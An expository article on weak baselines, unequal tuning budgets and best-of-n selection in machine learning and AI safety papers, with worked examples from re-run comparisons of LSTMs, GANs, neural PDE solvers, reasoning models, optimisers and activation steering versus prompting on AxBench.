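# Weak baselines and unattributed gains in AI safety method papers

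## What a baseline is for and how a comparison can mislead

AI safety researchers develop methods to detect false or deceptive answers from a language model, to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or lose hazardous knowledge, or to block the prompts that attackers write to get round such safeguards. To evaluate a new method, they usually run it and a simpler or established method, the *baseline*, on the same test and report the difference. Without a baseline, the new method's score means little. A detector that catches 90% of false answers is a real advance if existing tools catch 60%, but a waste of effort if a one-line rule catches 91%.

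A baseline is *weak* when researchers leave it out, fail to tune it, or deny it data, compute or information that the new method has. Tuning matters because nearly every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as how fast a network learns or how strongly an intervention acts. The *tuning budget* is the number of settings researchers try for a method before they report its result, and it can change which method scores higher. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) attributes part of the language model RoBERTa's advantage over its predecessor BERT to a larger tuning budget. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, a paper on medical prediction, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) ask that a baseline be tuned and that a practitioner be able to see directly how it reaches its answer. The second requirement suits a hospital, but in AI safety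 it would rule out many fair baselines.

A method can also beat a strong baseline for some reason other than the one its inventors give. *Attribution* means showing which component of the method, or which difference in its set-up, caused the gain. The usual tool is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove or swap one component and measure how much of the gain disappears. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors too often propose many changes without ablations, when sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement. They also warned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. If either of two components is enough to produce the gain, removing just one leaves the gain unchanged, and a careless reader would conclude that neither matters.

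### The tools under comparison

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the vectors of numbers it computes on the way are its *activations*. A *linear probe* is about the simplest tool one can build on them. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a more elaborate tool, a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise.

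Other methods change the model itself. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training on examples of the outputs they want. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) reduce how many numbers have to be trained. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

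The usual metric for detectors is *AUROC*, the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector of deception scores two deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones at 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks the deceptive answer higher in three of the four pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

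### Four things to compare with

The simplest baseline is the unmodified model, or a predictor that gives the same answer every time. It is worth running even when it seems too easy to beat. One published model in the re-analysis by Wolfrath and colleagues predicted which COVID-19 patients would die with an accuracy of just over 90%, but only 1.83% of patients in the data died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 98% of the time. The model's AUROC of around 0.7 shows that it did carry some information, which could not be seen from the accuracy. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of machine learning papers, found no report of an uninformed baseline in 91% of cases.

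A random control keeps a method the same but swaps in something random for the part credited with the result. Steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, often by adding a vector that represents some concept. The control adds a random vector of the same length instead. If the behaviour shifts just as much, the effect did not come from the chosen direction.

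Then there is the cheapest method that does the job, which might be a sentence in the prompt, a keyword filter or a linear probe. Losing to it is more embarrassing than losing to a famous competitor, and it happens. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model write quick baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals. They scored each baseline as

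(baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor),

so that 0 means no better than doing nothing and 1 means as good as the published deep learning method. The median was 0.955, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published score. "Simple" is generous here: more than half of the working scripts used gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard technique, and the model could read the score it had to reach for most tasks. Even so, these were scripts with a 30-minute limit, on ordinary processors, up against the central results of papers in major journals.

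The last baseline is the best established method, which is what "state of the art" usually means. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* found near-universal agreement that papers should include a state-of-the-art baseline, but only vague agreement on what counts as one. A new method needs this comparison to show that it advances the field. It also needs the comparison with a low-resource baseline to show that it justifies the resources it uses, because beating a famous but resource-intensive competitor does not show this.

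### Which baselines are admissible

A baseline has to do the same job as the new method, with the same access to the model and under the same threat model (the assumptions about what an adversary can see and do). Otherwise, the new method can look worse than a baseline that could not have been used in its place.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) sets the task of steering a model to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Prompting is a fair baseline for this task because anyone who can edit activations can also write an instruction, and the same judge can rate both outputs for the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA are fair baselines for the same reasons.

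Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model and then publish the weights. An instruction never to discuss the topic is not a useful baseline here, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the instruction out of the prompt. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) grant that prompts and filters don't change the weights. They defend both as baselines for *unlearning* (training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model) when users can reach the model only through the developer's interface and ask ordinary questions, without trying to trick it. In that setting only the outputs matter, and a filter can change outputs as well as training can.

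Their argument also implies that a paper excluding prompting because attackers may hold the weights should test its own method against such attackers. Most unlearning benchmarks of the time examined only outputs, and other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning is a brittle way to make a model forget. Without a test against attackers who hold the weights, the paper uses the threat model only to rule out a competing method.

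### How comparisons go wrong

The failures in the safety literature come in a handful of forms:

- Researchers omit an obvious alternative, such as a plain prompt, and compare the new method only with its close relatives.
- They withhold from the baseline some information that the new method uses.
- They tune the new method with care and run its rival on whatever settings it came with.
- They search longer on one side, with more attempts or more compute, and report the best result.
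- They test a defence on outdated attacks, although a real attacker would adapt to it.
- They score both methods against faulty labels whose errors happen to favour one of them.
- They select test sets on which the new method does well.
- They change several things together and credit the gain to the one in the title.

Unequal search is unusual among these because one can work out in advance how large the illusion will be.

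### Best of twenty

Suppose methods A and B are equally good. On some test, each method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. A's inventors run A 20 times and report the best run, but they run B only once.

B's expected score is 70. For A, the best of *n* runs falls below some value *x* only if all *n* runs do, so if a single run falls below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), the best of *n* does so with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, show that when single-run scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score equals the single-run mean plus the single-run standard deviation times a constant that depends only on *n*. For 20 runs the constant is 1.87, so A's expected score is 71.87, and the paper reports, on average, a gain of 1.87 points where none exists.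 Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest, and 20 of them are A's, so A appears to win 20 times out of 21.

| Runs of A | Expected lead over one run of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | about 2.50 |
| 1,000 | about 3.24 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation used for the last two rows, (0.2069 · ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. The lead grows quickly at first and then slowly, so a handful of unreported extra runs already causes much of the distortion. The lead is also proportional to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs leads by 3.7 points.

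Accuracy can vary by about a point when a model is retrained with the same settings. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times without changing any setting. The middle half of the accuracies spanned 0.98 points for the image classifier and 1.20 points for the reading-comprehension model. The median gap between successive published results on the same two tests was slightly smaller, at 0.86 and 1.15 points.

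The standard fix is a held-out test set. The researchers pick the best of A's 20 runs using one set of examples, the validation set, then score that run once on different examples that played no part in the choice. If its 71.87 was luck with the validation examples, the luck does not carry over, so its expected test score is 70 and the gap to B disappears. Wu and colleagues do this on a small scale when they choose the steering strength on half of their instructions and score it on the other half.

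Scoring the selected run on a separate test set fully removes the advantage of trying more runs only if the runs differ by luck alone. In the formula of Bajgar and colleagues, the selected run's lead on the test set equals its lead on the validation set multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores, if scores are equally spread on both sets. The lead therefore disappears only when the correlation is zero. With fixed settings, the researchers measured rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18. When they varied the reading model's settings at random, the correlation rose to 0.83, and the selected run's expected test score rose from 61.3% with one try to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty.

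The two-point gain is real, in the sense that the selected model is better. But it isn't evidence that A is better than B, because 20 tries might have turned up an equally good version of B. Giving both methods the same tuning budget fixes this, which a held-out set cannot do. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten settings for each kind of probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose among them on validation data and reported results on test data. If the budgets have already differed, *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends publishing the expected best validation score for every number of settings up to the number tried, so that readers can compare two methods at the same budget.

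Public leaderboards allow the same selection. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between anonymous answers from two models, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for a company that competes there, entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a company free to publish only the higher score would benefit from it. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If those margins represent two standard deviations, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real.

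Selecting models on the test set and using extra running time can inflate a method's lead over its baselines, as Zhang and Zhao (2026) found with their own program, Orcetra, in *Winning by Peeking*. Orcetra tries many prediction models on a table of data and keeps the best. It had apparently beaten two established programs, coming first on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it had chosen its models using the test set, and it had used a median of 120 seconds per dataset under a nominal limit of 60, while the other two programs used 62 and 70. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins on them fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over either program was no longer statistically significant.

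They then ablated their own protocol by scoring the same searches under both selection rules on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when they selected the model on the test set and 32.7% when they used a validation set, so selecting on the test set added 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the rest to unequal compute, but largely by subtraction, so that part of the attribution is less secure.

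Peeking raised accuracy by only 0.27 points on average, about a fifth of the 1.30 that a common rule of thumb predicted. The rule multiplies the standard deviation by √(2 ln *n*), which is too high. For 20 tries it gives 2.45, while the exact constant is 1.87. The baselines also differ slightly, because the authors compared the peeked choice with an already well-chosen model and the rule compares it with an average one. But the authors attribute the gap mainly to testing all the candidates on the same examples, since an easy batch raises every candidate's score and gives none of them an advantage. The 1.87 points above assume that luck is independent across runs, so a team whose 20 runs all answer the same questions should usually expect a smaller spurious gain.

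## What happened when machine learning results were re-run with tuned baselines

Researchers in several branches of machine learning have repeated published comparisons after tuning the baseline as carefully as the newer method. Most of these re-runs come from outside AI safety. The newer method's lead usually shrank and often disappeared. Some of the re-runs were themselves flawed, and in one case a second group recovered much of the gain that the first group's re-run had eliminated.

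### Recurrent networks and image generators

In 2017 the standard network for modelling text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads word by word and carries a memory forward. Newer designs had scored better than it on a common test, the Penn Treebank. The test measures *perplexity*, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words. The recurrent highway network had reached 65.4 with 24 million parameters, while an LSTM with 28 million had reached 69.0.

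Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-ran the LSTM, the highway network and a third design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave each design the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM scored 58.3 (lower is better), the automatically found design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three beat their published scores at about that size, but the LSTM improved by more than ten points and the highway network by about three, so the LSTM overtook the highway network. Retraining with new random seeds moved scores by roughly 0.4, so luck probably doesn't explain the reversal.

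The researchers who re-ran the comparison suspect that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily during development, which is hard to avoid. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. On another dataset, Enwik8, they trained the models for only about a tenth as long as the inventors had. The LSTM and the highway network scored nearly the same, and neither matched the highway network's best published score, so the Enwik8 results do not show which is better after full training.

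On a third dataset, WikiText-2, earlier researchers had used settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with those settings and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2 (lower is better). That 10.4-point difference is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the best and worst of the three designs on the same data.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. The variants differ mainly in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The researchers used the same architecture throughout, with one partial exception, and tried 100 random settings per variant on each of four datasets. They then retrained each variant 50 times with its best settings for each dataset. Their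 score measures how far the statistics of the generated images lie from those of real images, so lower is better.

No variant won on every dataset. WGAN GP beat an early version, the non-saturating GAN, on celebrity faces (30.0 against 55.0, where lower is better) but did worse on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8). Lucic and colleagues also plotted the expected best score against the number of settings tried, and found that a worse variant with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget.

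"Are GANs Created Equal?" reported no evidence that any variant consistently beats the non-saturating GAN, but its own averages fit poorly with that conclusion. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) scored better on all four datasets. Its lead was only 0.1 points on digits, but it was 5 points on clothing and nearly 14 on faces, where scores typically varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds. The non-saturating GAN's good settings did carry over better from one dataset to another, which matters to anyone who cannot run a new search each time.

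Old methods also did well in other fields. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural recommenders from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce 12, and 11 of those could be beaten by simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which in its basic form recommends items that people with similar histories chose.

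For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets. The algorithms were meant to train models that work on a kind of data absent from their training, such as scans from a new hospital. Minimising the average error on the training data, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm for this task is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer has no labelled scans from the new hospital, so researchers who tune on such scans give their method information it would lack in use.

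### Neural solvers for fluid equations

Partial differential equations describe how fluids move. Standard solvers approximate the answer on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answers faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed this work and set two rules for a fair comparison:

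- Compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare with a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question.

The first rule prevents misleading speed comparisons between methods that differ in accuracy. Researchers often train a network on the output of a very accurate solver and then compare the network's speed with that of the same solver. The network is faster but less accurate. Running the solver on a coarser grid could also make it orders of magnitude faster at the expense of accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that the network is an improvement.

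McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of a neural solver with that of a standard one, and 76 claimed the neural solver was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed and 2 were doubtful. The reviewers were lenient, since they passed an article on a rule whenever they were unsure. By their table, about 40 articles broke the first rule and about 25 the second, and a few broke both. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

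They then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In one, a different standard method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells replaced a solver on a grid of 64 by 64. The stronger baseline beat the neural solver in seven of the ten cases. Six of the re-runs show the range:

| Equation | Published result for the neural solver | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
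| Navier–Stokes | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The seven-in-ten figure is not an estimate for the whole field, because the sample was mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. A sevenfold speed-up against a strong baseline is still useful and would have been enough for a good paper.

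Stronger baselines correct only published results, so McGreivy and Hakim looked separately for bad results that researchers had left out. They drew a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks. This approach is popular but far slower than standard solvers on these problems, and they assume its users know this. They argue that if results did not influence reporting, articles on fast and slow methods would mention speed equally often. But 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a win (80%) compared speed in the abstract, while only 5 of the 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks (8%) did.

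That contrast overstates the bias. The review included only articles that compared speed with a standard solver, so all 76 did so by design. Only seven of the physics-informed articles compared speed at all, and five of them (71%, not far from 80%) did so in the abstract. Better evidence of bias is that 53 of the 60 physics-informed articles left out a speed comparison they would probably have lost, although some may have had a goal other than speed. Only 4 of the 82 reviewed articles reported losing, and three articles used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the body, both of which also look suspicious. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof.

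### Reasoning training and code evolution

In early 2025 several groups further trained R1-Distill, a small model from DeepSeek, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They reported large gains on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested these models on the same software and hardware, with ten random seeds for each small test.

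The original model averaged 28.7%. Three versions called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR still improved on the original, averaging 37.0%. It also scored 30.3% on the 2025 competition, compared with 22.3% for the original model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues were too harsh on at least one model. STILL-3 averaged 34.7%, six points above the original model, but they counted this as no significant improvement. Single runs of either model varied with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and averaging ten runs cuts that by about two thirds. The six-point gain is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain. The gain was only 1.7 points on the 2025 questions, so they were right to doubt that it generalises.

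In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models gave big, stable gains. OpenThinker rose from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 competition and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 one. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning works, but weaker evidence that it works better than reinforcement learning, because OpenThinker started from a model that had not been fine-tuned this way, while R1-Distill already had been and may have had less left to gain.

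*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) re-tested methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a search procedure decides which ones to build on. Google DeepMind used one such system, AlphaEvolve, to improve several mathematical bounds. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so the paper compared its baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open system with tens of settings.

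The simplest baseline asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of quality, and asks for another batch. With $20 per problem, the second baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems and tied on two, while independent sampling matched or beat it on four. Each baseline also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten combinatorial optimisation tasks, where every method could generate 50 programs.

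The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is open to two objections. The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the cost, so any single win or loss may be luck. It also gave ShinkaEvolve a mix of cheap and expensive Gemini models, while the baselines used only the strongest. At equal cost, the comparison fairly tests what a buyer gets for $20, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the search procedure.

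Another experiment comes closer to explaining where the gains come from. On the uncertainty inequality problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method, simple or complex, now reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. People chose both formulations, so this larger improvement should not be credited to the search procedure.

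### The procedure they share

The re-runs differ in detail, but together they give a procedure that applies equally well to safety methods such as unlearning or out-of-distribution detection. Researchers put all the methods in one code base, give each the same tuning budget, run each with several seeds, and choose settings on data not used for the final score.

A single code base matters because the software around a model changes its results. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model, s1.1-7B, in two evaluation programs with the same settings and got 22.2% and 17.7%. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Prompts also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. The system found its best published result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a bare prompt.

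Methods given equal tuning budgets may still need different settings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared two optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights) and found that the best learning rate for the newer one, Muon, was about a third of the best rate for the standard one, AdamW. Muon's results worsened sharply above its best rate, so a shared rate chosen for AdamW would have handicapped it. Giving each method the same number of trials also slightly favours methods with fewer settings, because two settings are easier to tune in 100 trials than six. Lucic and colleagues accept this bias because practitioners face the same difficulty.

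The choice of tuner also affects how many runs are needed. For one LSTM with six settings to tune, a grid of five values each would need 15,625 runs. The automatic tuner that Melis and colleagues used needed about 1,500, still far more than most authors run for a baseline.

Gideoni and colleagues show how selecting on too little data can inflate results. They had several systems design *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Each system picked its best scaffold using roughly 100 noisy results on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 questions, the scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. A plain majority vote over several answers fell by only about 5 points and scored higher than all the scaffolds. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the majority vote's drop, but much of the scaffolds' additional drop was due to luck in selection.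 When the scaffolds were re-tested ten times on the 2024 questions, their accuracy was also lower than it had been during selection.

Some re-runs follow only part of the procedure. Lucic and colleagues chose settings by their scores on test images, although they reduced the effect of luck by retraining each winner 50 times.

### The dispute over optimisers

AdamW has long been the default optimiser for training language models, but the inventors of several rivals claimed to reach the same loss with half the training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tuned AdamW and ten rivals on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no further change met that threshold.

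Many earlier optimizer papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that retuning the learning rate alone made this baseline up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many new optimizers were claimed to provide. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In a projection to 7 billion parameters, Muon did slightly worse than AdamW.

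In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed that Muon's advantage over AdamW declines as models grow. In their experiments, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The main question is how settings should change as a model grows, because a full search on the largest models takes too much compute. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best settings of their smaller models and extrapolated. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. For Muon, they adjusted only the learning rate with size because they judged that its other settings, including weight decay, could stay fixed.

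Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the update rules Wen and colleagues used, the amount of shrinkage is the learning rate times a coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that this amount should fall in proportion to the model's width for both Muon and AdamW. A fixed coefficient roughly achieves this for AdamW, because its best learning rate already falls with width. Muon's best learning rate stays about the same in most layers, so a fixed coefficient shrinks the weights of wide models too much. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

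This makes it likely that Wen and colleagues under-tuned Muon at the largest size, the same mistake they had found others making with AdamW. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups used different data and batch sizes, and Wen and colleagues trained some models on up to sixteen times as much text per parameter. Neither group found anything close to a twofold gain from Muon after tuning AdamW properly.

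Both groups measured efficiency mainly by training data or by computation counts that exclude the optimiser's own calculations. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) also compares running time and tuning effort, using two language models and two image classifiers. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal time, it still led on images, but AdamW led on language. The standard Muon code spent more than half of the training time on the optimiser's own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite implementations that cut the extra computation to under 10%, so AdamW's lead on language may not hold for a developer who uses one. With a single setting picked at random for each optimiser, the expected shortfall in performance was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW.

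## Leaving out the obvious alternative: steering and prompting

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can steer it by editing its activations or prompt it with instructions. Researchers published steering methods for years before anyone compared them with prompting across hundreds of behaviours. Wu and colleagues did so in January 2025 with their benchmark AxBench, and prompting performed much better. Later work found that several of the steering methods had been poorly set up, and a few newer ones now outperform the AxBench prompts.

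### How steering works

Suppose the aim is to make a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. A common recipe is *difference-in-means*. The developer collects some texts that mention the bridge and some that don't, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the gap between the two averages:

*w* = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

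The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being English prose, and ideally leaves only the concept. While the model processes text, the developer adds the vector to the activation *h* of each token (a word or part of a word) at that layer, multiplied by a strength α:

*h* ← *h* + α*w*

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Adding this vector at a strength of 4 changes an activation of (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2).

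The steering strength needs to be chosen carefully. In an example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a model steered towards hair wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair at a well-chosen strength, but repeated the word "hair" over and over at a high one.

Another way to get the vector is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features, each with its own direction. To steer, the developer picks the feature whose label matches the concept and uses its direction as *w*. This method is appealing because one round of training yields thousands of directions without labelled examples.

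Arad and colleagues list uses of steering from earlier papers, including reducing hallucinations and social bias. Advocates also hoped that steering would work where prompts and fine-tuning fail, for instance against jailbreaks. It was hard to tell whether steering did any of this better than an instruction would. According to Wu and colleagues, no benchmark compared the proposed methods directly, and existing tests covered only a few methods at a small scale.

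### The AxBench comparison

AxBench steers two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each of these four settings, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and the rest were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to unrelated requests.

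For the prompting baseline, a language model read the concept's description and wrote an instruction to include it, which the researchers put in front of the user's request. Every method then had to answer ten everyday requests per concept. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it brought in the concept (*C*), how relevant it was to the request (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

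score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its overall score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another example, a model steered towards China was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. The harmonic mean therefore penalises a method that forces the concept in at the expense of the answer.

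Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect whether a text contains a concept. The table gives averages over the four settings.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
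| ReFT-r1 (the benchmark team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.914 |

Unequal tuning cannot explain prompting's lead. For every concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method and scored the best one on held-out requests. Prompting has no strength to tune and got a single attempt. Its lead also grew with model size. On the smaller model, prompting scored about 0.7, the same as LoReFT and not far above ReFT-r1's better result of 0.633. On the larger model, it scored about 1.07, while LoReFT reached 0.77 and difference-in-means at most 0.32.

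In the detection test, a bag of words scored an AUROC of 0.914, far above the plain SAE's 0.695. The bag of words ignores the model's activations and fits a simple classifier to the word counts in a text. However, it had labelled examples to learn from, while the plain SAE had only a label that an automatic pipeline had attached to the feature. When the researchers used the same examples to choose the feature, the SAE's AUROC rose to 0.917. The bag-of-words score is a bigger problem for the detection test itself. If counting words gets 0.914, GPT-4o-mini's texts must contain many giveaway words, and with the best method at 0.942, the test has little room to show what activations add.

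A direction can reliably indicate a concept without causing the model to write about it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, and choosing the SAE feature by its detection AUROC made its steering slightly worse.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems adequate for comparing averages. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, about the same as the 0.57 among the people. These correlations are modest, so a single rating is not very reliable, but random disagreement mostly averages out over 500 concepts.

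The choice of concepts is a bigger worry. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels favour particular words and symbols and miss abstract ideas, and they attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to this. Some of the labels are also strange targets for steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left punctuation and function words out of its human study because text successfully steered towards them looks the same as broken text.

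### Choosing better SAE features

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had picked the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input and have little influence on what the model writes next. To find features that do influence the output, the researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turned one feature up. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the words that the feature's direction promotes. This measure, which they call the feature's *output score*, takes one pass through the model and needs no labelled data.

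Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, and SAE steering on the 9B model then scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so they describe a two- to threefold improvement. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that different test requests or an unstable judge could explain why these scores were higher than AxBench's. The filter accounts only for the rise from 0.293 to 0.546 and from 0.387 to 0.470, so at the second layer most of the improvement over AxBench came before any filtering.

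The filtered scores also appear to cover fewer concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept too. A threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of the features in a separate sample from all layers. Prompting's score of about 1.07 is an average over all 500 concepts, and its score on the concepts left after filtering is unknown. Filtered SAEs still reached only about half of prompting's average over the full set.

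Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6. It still scored below prompting, although they claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines".

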